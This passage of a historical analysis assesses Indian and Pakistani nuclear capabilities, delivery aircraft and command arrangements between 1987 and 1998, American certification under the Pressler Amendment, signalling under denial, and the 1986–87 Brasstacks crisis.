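*New Delhi's Long Nuclear Journey* (Kampani 2014) provides the most detailed support for this, concluding that India could not deliver a nuclear weapon reliably until 1994–95. When the crisis began, the scientists had not even shown their prototype bomb to the air force. Until 1994 they worked with one modified Mirage and one test pilot. Arun Singh, a former defence minister who briefly took part in nuclear planning in 1990, told Chengappa he thought it "crazy" that the atomic research centre and the defence research organisation did not know about each other's progress. Nobody had decided who would control the weapons or how soon India would strike back.

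These accounts would conflict less if Perkovich's two dozen weapons were two dozen sets of parts. Cores and triggers could have been in storage while engineers were still struggling to attach a complete bomb to an aircraft. His mention of airbases is harder to explain, since twenty-four bombs would have been little use there with only one modified Mirage to carry them. On balance, India in May 1990 could probably have exploded a device and may have had the parts for several, but it could not have counted on dropping one from an aircraft.

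Many of Kampani's interviewees are anonymous, and Jayita Sarkar of Harvard objects in South Asian Voices' *Article Review* that other researchers cannot easily check what they told him. His account of the single Mirage and its pilot comes from Chengappa, so Kampani and Chengappa are not independent sources on that point. Sarkar does not propose an earlier date, but doubts that secrecy alone explains India's delay and suggests that the country was also short of money and technology. Kampani replies that money was never the problem.

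### Fitting the bomb to the Mirage

The scientists had designed their bomb without taking the Mirage into account, and it was too long. Officers worried about the point in take-off when the pilot raises the nose. One of them told Kampani that a skilled Mirage pilot could have managed it, "but not just any pilot". *When, exactly, did India get a nuclear weapon?* (2014), a commentary that quotes Kampani's article at length, describes other difficulties. The bomb's weight upset the aircraft's balance. Technicians had to rewire the Mirage so that the pilot could arm and release the bomb, but they lacked the manufacturer's computer codes. There was also a fear that the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion would disable the flight controls. In the early 1990s the air force was thinking in terms of one-way missions.

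India seems to have solved enough of these problems by the mid-1990s. The drop test of May 1994 fits Kampani's date of 1994–95, and two unnamed insiders said much the same in Outlook's *India Had Nukes And Delivery System In 1994*. Kampani also found evidence that engineers had modified warheads for ballistic missiles by 1996–97, though he is unsure whether the warheads were reliable enough to use.

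In early 1998 India could have dropped a nuclear bomb on Pakistan, but its arrangements for ordering an attack had hardly improved. About half a dozen scientists and civil servants controlled information about the programme. The head of the air force was told informally from 1996, and even in 1999 only four people at air headquarters knew of it. The air force did not know how many bombs there were, who held the codes for arming them, or what the government expected it to do with them. It had never rehearsed a nuclear mission with the scientists.

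Indian officials judged at least three prime ministers of the 1990s to be uninterested in the nuclear weapons and briefed their principal secretaries instead. If a Pakistani bomb destroyed Delhi, power was to pass to state governors and senior state civil servants, but nobody had told them anything about the weapons. After such an attack, India might therefore have had a usable bomb but no one able to order its use.

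The table gives the best estimate of what each country could have used at each date. "High" reliability means that independent sources agree or that later events confirmed the entry. "Medium" means that one informed source supports it. "Low" means that it depends on inference, an unconfirmed report or a witness with a motive to mislead.

| Date | Element | What India had | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
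| January 1987 | Fissile material | A stock of plutonium | Joeck | High |
| January 1987 | Device | A design tested once, but no weapons based on it | Kampani | Medium |
| January 1987 | Aircraft | None ready; work on the Mirage had begun | Nuclear Weapon Archive | Medium |
| January 1987 | Crews | Probably none with nuclear training | Inference from Kampani | Low |
| January 1987 | Command | The prime minister, with no full-time coordinator | Kampani | Medium |
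| May 1990 | Fissile material | More plutonium than in 1987 | Chari and colleagues | Medium |
| May 1990 | Device | A prototype under development | Kampani | Medium |
| May 1990 | Device | Parts for two dozen bombs | Perkovich, in Chari and colleagues | Low |
| May 1990 | Aircraft | One experimental Mirage | Kampani | Medium |
| May 1990 | Crews | One test pilot | Kampani | Medium |
| May 1990 | Command | Three people, with no plans or procedures | Kampani | Medium |
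| Early 1998 | Fissile material | Enough for the five explosions of that May | Nautilus Institute | High |
| Early 1998 | Device | A bomb that had passed a drop test | Nuclear Weapon Archive | Medium |
| Early 1998 | Aircraft | A few modified Mirages | Kampani | High |
| Early 1998 | Crews | Pilots who had never rehearsed with the scientists | Kampani | Medium |
| Early 1998 | Command | About six scientists and civil servants, with the air chief informally aware | Kampani | Medium |

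### Pakistan's cores and triggers

Pakistan probably had a working trigger before it had enough uranium for a core. On 11 March 1983 its atomic energy commission ran a "cold test", firing a trigger around a dummy core of natural uranium. The test was in tunnels near the Sargodha air base, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive. Abdul Qadeer Khan, whose enrichment plant competed with the commission, had told Zia by 1984 that he too had run a successful cold test, with a tungsten core, according to the Washington Institute's *Fighter Aircraft Could Give Iran Nuclear Delivery Option*. The Nuclear Museum counts more than twenty further Pakistani cold tests over the following decade.

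The uranium took longer to produce. Weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to about 90 percent. If the CIA's August 1984 estimate was right, Pakistan had enough of it no earlier than the second half of 1986, only months before the Brasstacks crisis. Chari and colleagues judge that both countries could have produced a crude device by 1987, and the Indian analyst Chawla (2022) also dates Pakistan's capability to that year. Neither source is precise enough to establish whether Pakistan could have produced a device in January 1987.

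Pakistan stopped producing weapons-grade uranium in July 1989 under heavy American pressure, then resumed after the 1990 crisis. The halt limited how many bombs Pakistan could build but did not remove the material it already had. Centrifuges produce enriched uranium as a gas, which chemists have to convert to metal before machinists can shape it into a bomb core. Pakistan could do this work with its existing stock even if the centrifuges produced no more.

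The American writers William Burrows and Robert Windrem claim that the CIA learned in May 1990 that Pakistan had converted its uranium to metal and machined two cores. They say Pakistan kept the cores near the other components and could have assembled a bomb in as little as three hours. Chari and colleagues could neither confirm nor rule this out. Senior American officials told them that decisive evidence about the programme arrived only in July, which casts some doubt on such a precise finding in May. The claim also fits poorly with the Indian belief that Pakistan already had three devices in 1988.

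Completing the bomb in three hours is plausible if the parts were stored close together and the technicians had practised. Getting it onto an aircraft would have added to that time.

The Nuclear Museum says that China tested a Pakistani bomb at its own test site on 26 May 1990, though neither government has confirmed this. If that is right, Pakistan's engineers knew from then on that their design worked.

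### Pakistan's aircraft

Pakistan had American F-16s well before 1990, and Chawla treats them as its means of delivering nuclear weapons from 1987. The export version lacked the wiring for nuclear weapons, but the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) thought Pakistan could have improvised it. American agencies disagreed at the time about whether Pakistan had done so.

The only comprehensive Pakistani account known to Chari and colleagues dates the first mock test of a weapon mated to an aircraft to 27 July 1990, after the crisis had passed. It says the air force and the atomic energy commission had worked towards the test for eight months, so they would have started in late November 1989 and been about two months short of it when the crisis peaked. Chari and colleagues found no independent confirmation. The account also states that the effort began after Pakistan had "confirmed" in 1988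 that India could deliver a bomb with its Soviet-built MiG-23s and MiG-27s. The Indian evidence points to the Jaguar and the Mirage instead, and suggests that India had no aircraft able to deliver a bomb in 1988. If the account is accurate about Pakistan's own effort, the air force was hurrying to match a capability India did not have.

Pakistan might have used a slower aircraft to deliver a bomb in an emergency. Burrows and Windrem report "solid evidence" that Pakistan had altered C-130 transport planes to drop a bomb on New Delhi. Pakistan had used C-130s in 1971 to drop drums of napalm on remote Indian posts, and the distances are short. Chari and colleagues think such a plane could plausibly have delivered a bomb in a surprise attack but would have had little chance against alert air defences or on a long flight.

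By the late 1990s Pakistan had more ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks weapons proliferation, counted 34 F-16s and cited American intelligence sources who considered aircraft more reliable than Pakistan's new missiles. FAS repeated reports that Pakistan had equipped several Chinese-built A-5s for nuclear bombs and that F-16 pilots had practised toss-bombing, in which the pilot releases the bomb while climbing and then turns away from the explosion.

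Pakistan's army and president controlled its weapons. Benazir Bhutto, who became prime minister in 1988, depended on briefings by American officials to learn about her country's programme, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive, which draws here on Burrows and Windrem. Indian intelligence believed that by August 1990 Pakistan had adopted a policy of using nuclear weapons as a first resort in a war. Even if it had, it would still have needed procedures for carrying out the policy, and it created a separate staff for its nuclear forces only after the 1998 tests.

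General Aslam Beg, who commanded the Pakistani army in 1990, must have known what his country had, but his figures are little help. He said that India had 60 or 70 devices by 1989, more than twice Perkovich's figure and far more than Kampani's evidence allows. He also said that Pakistan had only 30 weapons after ten years of production. Without a starting date, that average of three a year doesn't show how many Pakistan had in 1990. At other times he said only that people believed Pakistan had a nuclear capability, that Pakistan denied it, and that the uncertainty was itself a deterrent.

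| Date | Element | What Pakistan had | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1987 | Fissile material | Perhaps enough uranium for a first device | Chari and colleagues | Medium |
| January 1987 | Device | A trigger that had passed cold tests | Nuclear Weapon Archive | Medium |
| January 1987 | Aircraft | F-16s, probably not yet modified | Chawla | Low |
| January 1987 | Crews | Probably none with nuclear training | Inference from Chari and colleagues | Low |
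| January 1987 | Command | Zia, who received reports from the scientists | Washington Institute | Medium |
| May 1990 | Fissile material | The stock produced before July 1989 | Chari and colleagues | Medium |
| May 1990 | Device | Two cores, three hours from assembly | Burrows and Windrem, in Chari and colleagues | Low |
| May 1990 | Aircraft | Possibly a C-130; the F-16 in doubt | Chari and colleagues | Low |
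| May 1990 | Crews | Preparing for the mock test of July | Pakistani account, in Chari and colleagues | Low |
| May 1990 | Command | Army and president, not the prime minister | Nuclear Weapon Archive | Medium |
| Early 1998 | Fissile material | Enough for the tests of that May | The tests | High |
| Early 1998 | Device | Devices it could explode within weeks | The tests | High |
| Early 1998 | Aircraft | F-16s, with A-5s or Mirages as alternatives | Wisconsin Project | Medium |
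| Early 1998 | Crews | Some F-16 pilots practised in toss-bombing | FAS | Low |
| Early 1998 | Command | The army, without a separate nuclear staff | Date of the staff's creation | Medium |

### Reasons to exaggerate or deny

Indian governments of the 1990s had good reason to deny having nuclear weapons, because they feared American sanctions, and in particular that Washington would block International Monetary Fund support for India's fragile economy. Strategists who wanted India to have the bomb had a reason to say it had been built early. Subrahmanyam believed that Pakistan had attempted nuclear blackmail in May 1990, and an Indian deterrent completed a few months earlier would have been ready for it. Chari and colleagues suspect that the story of two dozen weapons was either disinformation or an honest mistake by people who overestimated what they knew.

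The air force officers who spoke to Kampani had a grievance against the scientists, who they believed had "hijacked" the programme. Their stories of a bomb that did not fit its aircraft made the scientists look bad. A senior defence official dismissed the military's complaints as largely a matter of "privilege and pride", but he did not dispute that officials had kept information from the armed forces.

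Before 1990 Pakistan wanted India to believe that Pakistan had a bomb, but it also wanted Washington to be able to say that it did not, because American law made aid depend on this. After the aid had stopped and Beg had retired, he became the leading advocate of the view that Pakistan's nuclear capability had prevented several Indian attacks. That view depended on the capability having been serious enough for India to fear. American sources were not neutral either. Some CIA officials had been angry since 1988 that their government had not imposed sanctions on Pakistan, and alarming evidence supported their case for sanctions.

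Testimony is more credible when it is inconvenient for the person giving it. A Pakistani writer proud of the programme would have had reason to place the mock test before the 1990 crisis, so the date of 27 July 1990 is more credible than an earlier one would have been. Indian officials who say they had no usable bomb are admitting that they left the country without a nuclear response to Pakistan. However, many of them also maintain that Washington invented the nuclear side of the crisis, which is easier to argue if neither country had a usable bomb.

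## How a denied capability was made known

A government can deter an attack with a weapon it denies having, as long as its rival learns of the weapon some other way. India expected Pakistan to deny having a bomb whether or not it had one, so the denial gave Indian officials no reason to change their estimate.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability using new evidence, shows why some sources count for more than others. The more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, the more it should raise the estimate. Suppose Indian officials think there is a 0.30 probability that Pakistan can build a bomb at short notice, and then hear one of the statements below. The numbers are invented.

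| Statement | Chance of hearing it if Pakistan can build a bomb | Chance if it cannot | India's revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistani denial | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Pakistani hint | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| American warning | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |

A hint from Pakistan that it had a bomb was weak evidence, because a country without one also has reason to boast. A warning from the United States was stronger evidence. The United States had better intelligence than the press, and for most of the 1980s it had a motive to play the programme down because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

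### Hints and leaks

Pakistani officials hinted at a nuclear capability for years. In 1978 Zia told a Saudi newspaper that a Pakistani bomb, if there were one, would strengthen the whole Muslim world. In 1984 Abdul Qadeer Khan told an Urdu newspaper that Pakistan could enrich uranium to weapons grade. Khan's interview with an Indian journalist in January 1987 and Zia's remark to Time magazine that March are better known. Chari (2013), in *Nuclear Signaling in South Asia*, reports that it is still unclear whether Khan meant to address India, the United States or his own countrymen.

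Chari and colleagues note that between 1987 and 1990 Pakistan's most senior leaders often spoke of mutual nuclear deterrence on the subcontinent while denying that Pakistan was a nuclear-weapon state. They could say both because having a nuclear "capability" did not necessarily mean having a weapon. General Beg turned this contradiction into a doctrine, saying that "this state of uncertainty and ambiguity" served as "a meaningful deterrent".

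Uncertainty deters only if the attacker's estimate of the risk stays high enough, and Beg relied on others, including India, to keep it high. In 1979 American officials noted India's persistent efforts to publicise the Pakistani programme through editorials and news stories. Indian officials presumably hoped that foreign governments would stop the programme, but each story also advertised the capability that Pakistan was denying.

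The American press and Congress also publicized claims about Pakistan's nuclear program. In December 1982 Newsweek alleged that China had given Pakistan uranium and bomb blueprints. In June 1984 Senator Alan Cranston said that Pakistan could make several weapons a year. He was probably overstating its progress, since the CIA still thought that August that Pakistan was years from having the necessary uranium. Burr has also published State Department memoranda on the reporter Seymour Hersh's persistent attempts in those years to obtain intelligence about Pakistani nuclear smuggling.

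Criminal cases were harder to dismiss as rumour. In July 1987 American authorities arrested a Pakistani, Arshed Pervez, on charges of illegally procuring nuclear materials. A country that only wanted others to believe it had a nuclear capability would have had little need to buy such materials in secret.

### What India knew

American records from 1979 give some idea of how good India's own intelligence was. In January an Indian official told American diplomats that Pakistan could weaponize within two or three months. The State Department answered that Pakistan would need three to five years, even with a priority effort. Later that year Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wrote to President Carter that India had "detailed knowledge" of the enrichment programme, and that Prime Minister Morarji Desai had written to Zia about his concerns. In a private meeting, probably with the American ambassador,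 Desai said that if he found Pakistan ready to test a bomb he would act at once to "smash it".

These documents show that India took Pakistan's programme seriously well before either crisis, but they do not establish that Pakistan already had a deterrent. India knew about a plant that had yet to produce enough uranium for a bomb. Desai was also talking about attacking the programme, which hardly suggests that it deterred him.

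Some Pakistani testimony would put the bomb closer in time to the plant. Abdul Sattar, a former foreign minister, later claimed that Pakistan had developed a device as early as 1983, and the retired brigadier Feroz Hassan Khan has described a large bomb that a C-130 could have carried by 1984. Both dates are hard to reconcile with the CIA's estimate of August 1984, and neither man was reporting what India believed. The records of 1979 establish that India was watching closely, but it could still be wrong by years, as was the official who spoke of two or three months.

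### The Pressler Amendment

American officials first raised the evidence with Pakistan privately. When they showed Zia photographs of Kahuta in February 1979, he called the idea of a secret plant there ridiculous. In April, Carter cut off aid under a law on enrichment technology. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Congress waived the law for six years, and the Reagan administration agreed to provide $3.2 billion in military and economic aid over five years.

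The private warnings continued in July 1982, when Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to see Zia in secret. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, Walters told Zia that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistan's clandestine procurement. Zia denied everything. Walters reported in a cable quoted by Dawn that Zia either did not know or was "the most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met".

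In August 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which barred aid to Pakistan from 1 October that year unless the president provided a written certification each fiscal year. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the president had to certify that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that the proposed aid would significantly reduce the risk of its possessing one. The ban originally covered all assistance, but Congress narrowed it to military assistance in 1996.

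The condition concerns possession of a device. It does not mention enriched uranium, cores or triggers, and the subsection does not define when a set of parts becomes a device. If Pakistan kept a core in one building and a trigger in another, it could argue that it complied. The law therefore gave Pakistan a reason, unrelated to safety or to India, to leave its weapons unassembled.

By July 1987 Pakistan was violating Reagan's "red line" of five percent enrichment, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the American arms control agency, wanted to cut off aid over the Pervez case under a different law. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) concludes that the White House put the Afghan war ahead of enforcement. Adelman's memorandum to the president, *Certification on Pakistan*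 (1987), records that Secretary of State George Shultz recommended in November that the president certify that Pakistan had no device.

In November 1988 Reagan again certified that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, but he warned Congress that as Pakistan's capabilities grew, the judgement might become "difficult or impossible to make with any degree of certainty". President Bush made the same certification in 1989 and added that Pakistan was continuing its efforts.

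These statements probably helped Pakistan's deterrent more than any Pakistani hint. Chari and colleagues argue that Washington "inadvertently lent credibility" to the deterrent in New Delhi, where it mattered most, by warning about Pakistan's progress and urging it to stop. Indian officials could discount the certificates because they knew that Washington needed Pakistan, but that was no reason to discount the warnings. An American president who says that Pakistan has no bomb, but that he may soon be unable to say so, is clearly describing a latent capability.

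Under the same law, if Zia had announced that Pakistan had a bomb, Reagan could not have signed the next certificate, and Pakistan would have risked losing a further aid package of about $4 billion over six years. Pakistani leaders could therefore talk about capability, technology and deterrence, but not claim to have a device.

### The refusal of October 1990

In October 1990 President Bush did not certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and the aid stopped. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that he had concluded Pakistan had developed a nuclear bomb. Under the law, doubt alone would have been enough to stop the aid, because a president who was unsure could not honestly certify. Senator Pressler told the Senate in 1995 that Bush "could no longer certify".

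Many Pakistanis replied that nothing had changed except the war in Afghanistan, which the Soviet army had left the year before. According to Joeck, they argued that the United States cast Pakistan aside once it had served its purpose. The complaint has some force. American officials later admitted that when they certified Pakistan in 1989, they knew it had probably crossed some of the earlier red lines. But Pakistan also resumed making weapons-grade uranium after the 1990 crisis, and officials said that decisive evidence reached them that July. Both the evidence and the willingness to act on it had probably changed.

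A refusal in 1987 would have endangered the Afghan war effort, so Washington would have refused only on very strong evidence. By late 1990 refusing did much less harm to US interests, so an Indian analyst should have treated the refusal as weaker evidence of a bomb than one in 1987 would have been, though still stronger than anything Pakistan said.

With the aid gone, Pakistan had less to lose by being candid. According to the Los Angeles Times, Pakistan's foreign minister confirmed the nuclear programme in late 1991. In February 1992 the foreign secretary, Shahryar Khan, told the Washington Post that Pakistan had the components and the knowledge to assemble a nuclear device. He did not admit to having assembled one. His statement was enough for deterrence, and it left Pakistan some room to argue that it could still meet Pressler's condition if relations improved.

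### India's open option

India had less need to hint at its capability after its 1974 nuclear explosion. It called its programme peaceful, but throughout the 1980s senior officials made clear that India reserved the right to deploy nuclear weapons if its security required them. They never said what circumstances would require this, and Chari and colleagues suspect the officials may not have agreed among themselves.

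Pakistan was vague about what it already had, while India's ambiguity concerned what it might do later. An option that India had not yet exercised should in principle have worried Pakistan less than a hidden bomb, but many in Pakistan's security establishment had always believed that India secretly acquired nuclear weapons in the 1970s, so "keeping the option open" sounded to them like a cover story.

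### A signal meant for Washington

A state that hints at a denied capability may be addressing a third party more than its rival. Narang (2009), in *Posturing for Peace*, classes Pakistan's posture until 1998 as catalytic, which means that a state uses its nuclear capability to make a third party intervene. He argues that Pakistan moved in 1998 to asymmetric escalation, the threat to use nuclear weapons first against a conventional invasion. He classes India's posture throughout as assured retaliation, the promise to answer a nuclear attack in kind. That is difficult to accept for the years before 1994, when India could not reliably have delivered a nuclear bomb.

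A catalytic signal would work roughly as follows. Indian divisions gather on the border. Pakistan starts visible activity around its nuclear stores, or a minister says something alarming to the American ambassador. Officials in Washington decide that a war could turn nuclear and press India to pull back. India does so because of that pressure, whether or not it fears the bomb itself.

On this theory, the American estimate of q matters most. A bomb that no aircraft can carry may be enough, and so may a bluff, a possibility that arises again in the 1990 Kashmir crisis. But Washington has to notice the signal, care about the outcome and have some influence over India, which had been close to Moscow since 1971.

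The strategy also conflicted with the Pressler Amendment. Pakistan had to alarm the White House enough that it would send an envoy to New Delhi, but the activity that caused this alarm was also evidence that Pakistan possessed a device. That evidence could prevent the next certification and so end American aid to Pakistan.

If the patron loses interest, the signal goes unanswered and the sender faces its rival with whatever it can actually use. For Pakistan in 1990, that may have been a transport plane and an unassembled bomb. The end of the Afghan war made losing the patron's interest a serious risk, but a patron can lose interest in an ally and still fear a nuclear war. *Introduction for Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments* describes third parties, chiefly the United States, mediating when India and Pakistan came close to major war at least three times in the decade after their tests.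 The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that much of the nuclear signalling since 1998 has been "noise" meant to put the adversary and third parties on notice, with no public evidence that Pakistan ever began preparing its weapons for use. Pakistan seems to have continued catalytic signalling after the date Narang gives for its change of posture.

### Mistakes that a denial protects

A government that denies its capability has no good way to correct a rival who misjudges it. Pakistan could correct an Indian underestimate only by displaying or testing a weapon, which would end the denial and its foreign aid. It could answer an overestimate by saying truthfully that it had no bomb, but India had little reason to believe this, since Pakistan would have said the same if it had one. Zia faced this second problem in early 1979, when some Indians thought Pakistan was months from a weapon and it was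 in fact years away. He could have told them so, but he was also denying that there was a plant at Kahuta and could not expect to be believed.

Indian guesses also erred by underestimating Pakistan's capability. General Sundarji, interviewed for a study of Brasstacks, dismissed Pakistan's capability in 1987 as "some work" meant to gain leverage with the Americans, and Chari writes that New Delhi received A. Q. Khan's threat and ignored it. Sundarji may well have been right that Pakistan had no deliverable weapon, but if Pakistan had been further along, nothing it was willing to say in public would have changed his mind.

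By 1990, according to Chari and colleagues, leaders on both sides were making public statements that showed worst-case thinking. But the Indian officials they interviewed remembered being quite relaxed about Pakistan's bomb. Perhaps the public statements were partly for effect, or the officials remembered being calmer than they were.

Chari and colleagues suggest that these mismatched beliefs may have encouraged caution. That is plausible for Pakistan, whose officials thought India's programme was mature and advanced. It is less convincing for India, because the Indians they describe had little reason to be deterred by Pakistan's bomb. These Indians believed that Pakistan had a few devices at most and could not deliver them effectively, and that India could survive a nuclear strike and then destroy Pakistan with conventional forces.

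## The Brasstacks crisis, 1986–87

In the summer of 1986 Rajiv Gandhi asked at a military briefing whether India had ever tested its ability to mobilise for war. The officers said no, so he approved an exercise to test it. *Krishnaswamy Sundarji* (Sharma, 2026) takes this account from the historian Probal DasGupta's new biography of General Sundarji, then the army chief. Sundarji had created India's first mechanised force and wanted to know whether his army could stop a Pakistani offensive and then carry the war into Pakistan.

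Officers worked through the first phase on maps in Delhi in May and June. The second, in November, was a computerised war game, and the third dealt with procedures for communications, electronic warfare and amphibious operations. In the fourth phase, planned for February and March 1987, troops would take tanks and live ammunition into the Rajasthan desert for a mock war. The exercise area measured about 160 by 240 kilometres and ran parallel to the Pakistani border.

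Pakistan's generals worried as much about the exercise's location as its size. A document from their headquarters, which Sharma quotes at second hand, describes Brasstacks as a plan to drive through the middle of Pakistan, between the towns of Bahawalpur and Khairpur, and cut the country in two. Pakistan had lost its eastern wing only fifteen years earlier. Zia also feared that a quick Indian advance would encourage separatists in Sindh and Balochistan.

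India's director of military operations told his Pakistani counterpart that troops would move into Rajasthan, and in November Gandhi assured Pakistan's prime minister, Muhammad Khan Junejo, that no attack was coming. But Krepon and Dowling's *Crisis Intensity and Nuclear Signaling in South Asia* cites a description of India's information sharing as "uncooperative and evasive". It also mentions a semi-formal understanding between the two countries about large exercises, which one senior Indian officer thought Sundarji might not have known about.

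### Counting the troops

Estimates of the exercise's size vary widely. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives more than half a million men in ten divisions and three brigades, while ADST, an American archive of diplomats' oral histories, lists sixteen divisions. In The Free Press Journal's *India's Most Dangerous Decade* (2026), DasGupta spoke of over 400,000 troops. Dawn reports about 600,000 near the border. The larger figures may include everyone from all three services who took part in any phase.

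The CIA's *India-Pakistan* (1987), a secret analysis dated 9 February, gives the most careful count of the troops, separating those near the border from those in the desert training area.

| Force | Source | Troops | Tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian, along the border | Pakistani estimate, in Krepon and Dowling | 250,000 | 1,300 |
| Indian, near the border | CIA | 160,000 | 600 |
| Indian, in the desert training area | CIA | 100,000 | 1,100 |
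| Pakistani, near the border | CIA | 145,000 | 850 |

The two Indian forces in the CIA's count add up to 260,000 men, close to the Pakistani estimate, which was if anything too low on tanks. Near the border the armies were about equal in men and Pakistan had more tanks, but with the desert force included, India had twice as many. Pakistan's commanders therefore had good reason to watch the desert force most closely. The CIA thought they would take that force's departure from the training area as proof that India was about to invade.

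### From the exercise to the withdrawals

Pakistan was holding its own winter exercises, one in the south and one in the north. They ended by December, but Indian intelligence noticed that the southern reserve had stayed in forward positions, ready for combat. In January Pakistan moved its two strike corps, the armoured formations it kept for an offensive, closer to the border in Punjab, crossing the Sutlej river. From there they threatened both the Indian state of Punjab and Kashmir. A former editor of Dawn credits the plan to General Aslam Beg, then chief of the general staff. Beg proposed to break into Jammu and Kashmir, farther north, if India attacked, and did not send large reinforcements to the exposed south.

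Beg's plan was a deterrent that needed no nuclear weapon, because it threatened to take territory India cared about. It also looked much like preparation for an attack. Krepon and Dowling write that Indian policymakers were seriously alarmed. India moved troops into defensive positions along the border and flew in reinforcements, and newspapers in both countries predicted war.

The two directors of military operations had a telephone hotline for such moments, but the former Dawn editor recalls an India Today report that they did not use it for 45 days, from some time in December until 23 January. Each army had to guess the other's intentions from its movements, and each defensive move gave the other side a reason to make one of its own.

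Tension peaked around 23 January, when the two governments agreed to talk and began using the hotline again. The next day Gandhi, who had been his own defence minister, gave the post to V. P. Singh, the finance minister. He also moved Arun Singh, Sundarji's closest civilian ally, out of the defence ministry. On 28 January the CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* (1987) reported that both countries seemed to be easing the crisis while continuing to deploy troops. It called the moves so far "insufficient to constitute war preparations".

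Pakistan's foreign secretary, Abdul Sattar, and India's acting foreign secretary, Alfred Gonsalves, led the talks in New Delhi. A news report reproduced by Sikh Heritage Education (1987) says each brought senior military or defence officials. According to the CIA's *Pakistan-India* (1987), Zia had apparently overruled his commanders by 4 February and agreed to withdraw an armoured division in return for a vague Indian promise to remove some units. The CIA analysts expected him to tell his critics that he had averted a war Pakistan could not win. Zia also went to India to watch a cricket match.

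Even after the agreement, the CIA warned on 9 February that a shooting incident could escalate quickly, because heavily armed regular troops faced each other across the border. By 18 February both armies had begun to pull back from a sector in Kashmir, according to another issue of the CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* (1987). On 2 March the two governments agreed to withdraw from all the frontier positions. India continued the exercise itself, which the CIA expected to last until April.

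### What the Americans did

Grant Smith, who ran the State Department's India desk, recalled in an ADST oral history that he and his counterpart on the Pakistan desk trusted both governments to manage the crisis, although the mobilisation "began to remind us of 1914". They kept public statements mild, and Washington worked through its ambassadors in New Delhi and Islamabad instead of sending an envoy.

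American officials helped most by correcting an Indian mistake about a Pakistani armoured division. Indian commanders had lost track of the division and thought it was in a threatening position near the border, when it was farther back, guarding possible invasion routes. The Americans knew this from satellites. They told India that the division was not where it thought, but would not say where it was. Robert Oakley, then on the National Security Council staff, remembered doing much the same for both countries. When one side's intelligence service produced an alarming report, the Americans checked it, usually found it exaggerated, and said so without giving the true positions.

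Smith says participants at a later conference confirmed that the information had helped. He also admits that the Americans' confidence in Gandhi was partly misplaced, since they later learned that Gandhi had relied on a small circle of advisers and had not coordinated properly with the rest of his government. American military attachés in New Delhi were more pessimistic at the time. According to Sharma, they thought Washington would have limited power to restrain India if fighting began, and that Pakistan would last no more than a month unless India blundered or stopped.

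Neither Smith nor Oakley mentions nuclear weapons in his account of the crisis, although ADST's introduction to these memories says that American diplomats were trying to prevent a nuclear war. The two accounts therefore give little support to Narang's catalytic theory, in which Pakistan uses its nuclear programme to draw in the United States. The American help that mattered was information about tanks, which Pakistan did not need a nuclear programme to get.

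### Did Sundarji want a war?

Some analysts suspect that Sundarji meant to provoke Pakistan into striking first, which would give India an excuse to invade and destroy Pakistan's nuclear programme before it produced a weapon. The motive is believable because India had considered bombing Kahuta since 1981.

Lieutenant General P. N. Hoon, who led India's Western Command during the crisis, believed that Brasstacks had the "larger aim of waging a war". He also wrote that Gandhi did not know how warlike the exercise had become. Krepon and Dowling cite one chronicler who says Sundarji later admitted intending to defeat Pakistan before it acquired a nuclear deterrent, though others dispute this. The bookseller Exotic India's summary of *Brasstacks and Beyond*, the main study of the crisis, says India "might have had larger, open-ended goals".

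Sundarji maintained that India had no intention of attacking in January, but was ready to strike deep into Pakistan if Pakistan attacked first. In ThePrint's *General Krishnaswamy Sundarji, soldier of the mind who rewrote India's military doctrine*, the editor Shekhar Gupta, who knew him, writes that Sundarji sometimes admitted he had over-reached, but argued that only an exercise on this scale could get his field commanders to think big, since most had never seen anything larger than a division move. Gupta calls the war that nearly followed "unwanted, unplanned". But Krepon wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *K. Sundarji and India's Bomb* (2009) that Sundarji died without making clear what he had in mind.

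Versions of the theory also differ on the target. In one that DasGupta describes, the Indian army drives through the desert to Kahuta, which he puts 500 miles from the border. That would have been a very hard way to destroy a plant that aircraft could bomb. Provoking a war and bombing Kahuta under cover of it makes more military sense. In another version, Brasstacks was a smokescreen for Operation Trident, a plan to capture Gilgit and Skardu in Pakistani-held Kashmir, and had little to do with the nuclear programme. India shelved that plan.

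Krepon and Dowling propose a good test, which is whether Sundarji's troops had enough supplies and ammunition for a campaign. Several accounts mention live ammunition, but troops can use it in an exercise without having enough to fight for weeks. One of Sundarji's close aides told Krepon in 2017 that the troops lacked such stocks. The aide had a reason to protect his old chief, but the CIA's analysis of 9 February supports his claim. It reported only minor activity at two Indian munitions depots near the border. Most Indian warships were in port, and the armoured forces in the desert were out of position to support an invasion.

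This evidence is limited because the crisis was already easing by 9 February and the CIA thought India could prepare a major invasion within 48 to 72 hours if it stopped trying to hide the preparations. An Indian general waiting for Pakistan to strike first might well have left his tanks in the training area until then.

On the available evidence, Brasstacks was more probably an ambitious exercise that frightened both sides than a plot to start a war, though Sundarji may have welcomed the chance to fight if Pakistan had blundered. Records showing that India sent enough ammunition and fuel to the desert for a long offensive would support the theory of a plot, but they would show only that India could have fought. An order to the air force to prepare a raid on Kahuta in January 1987 would be stronger evidence. A paper showing that Gandhi approved such a plan would establish that it was government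 policy and not one general's private hope. India's government has not clarified the matter.

The preventive-war theory also fits badly with the claim that Pakistan's nuclear capability kept the peace. If Sundarji did want a war, he wanted it soon because Pakistan had not yet finished its bomb.

### The scientist and the journalist

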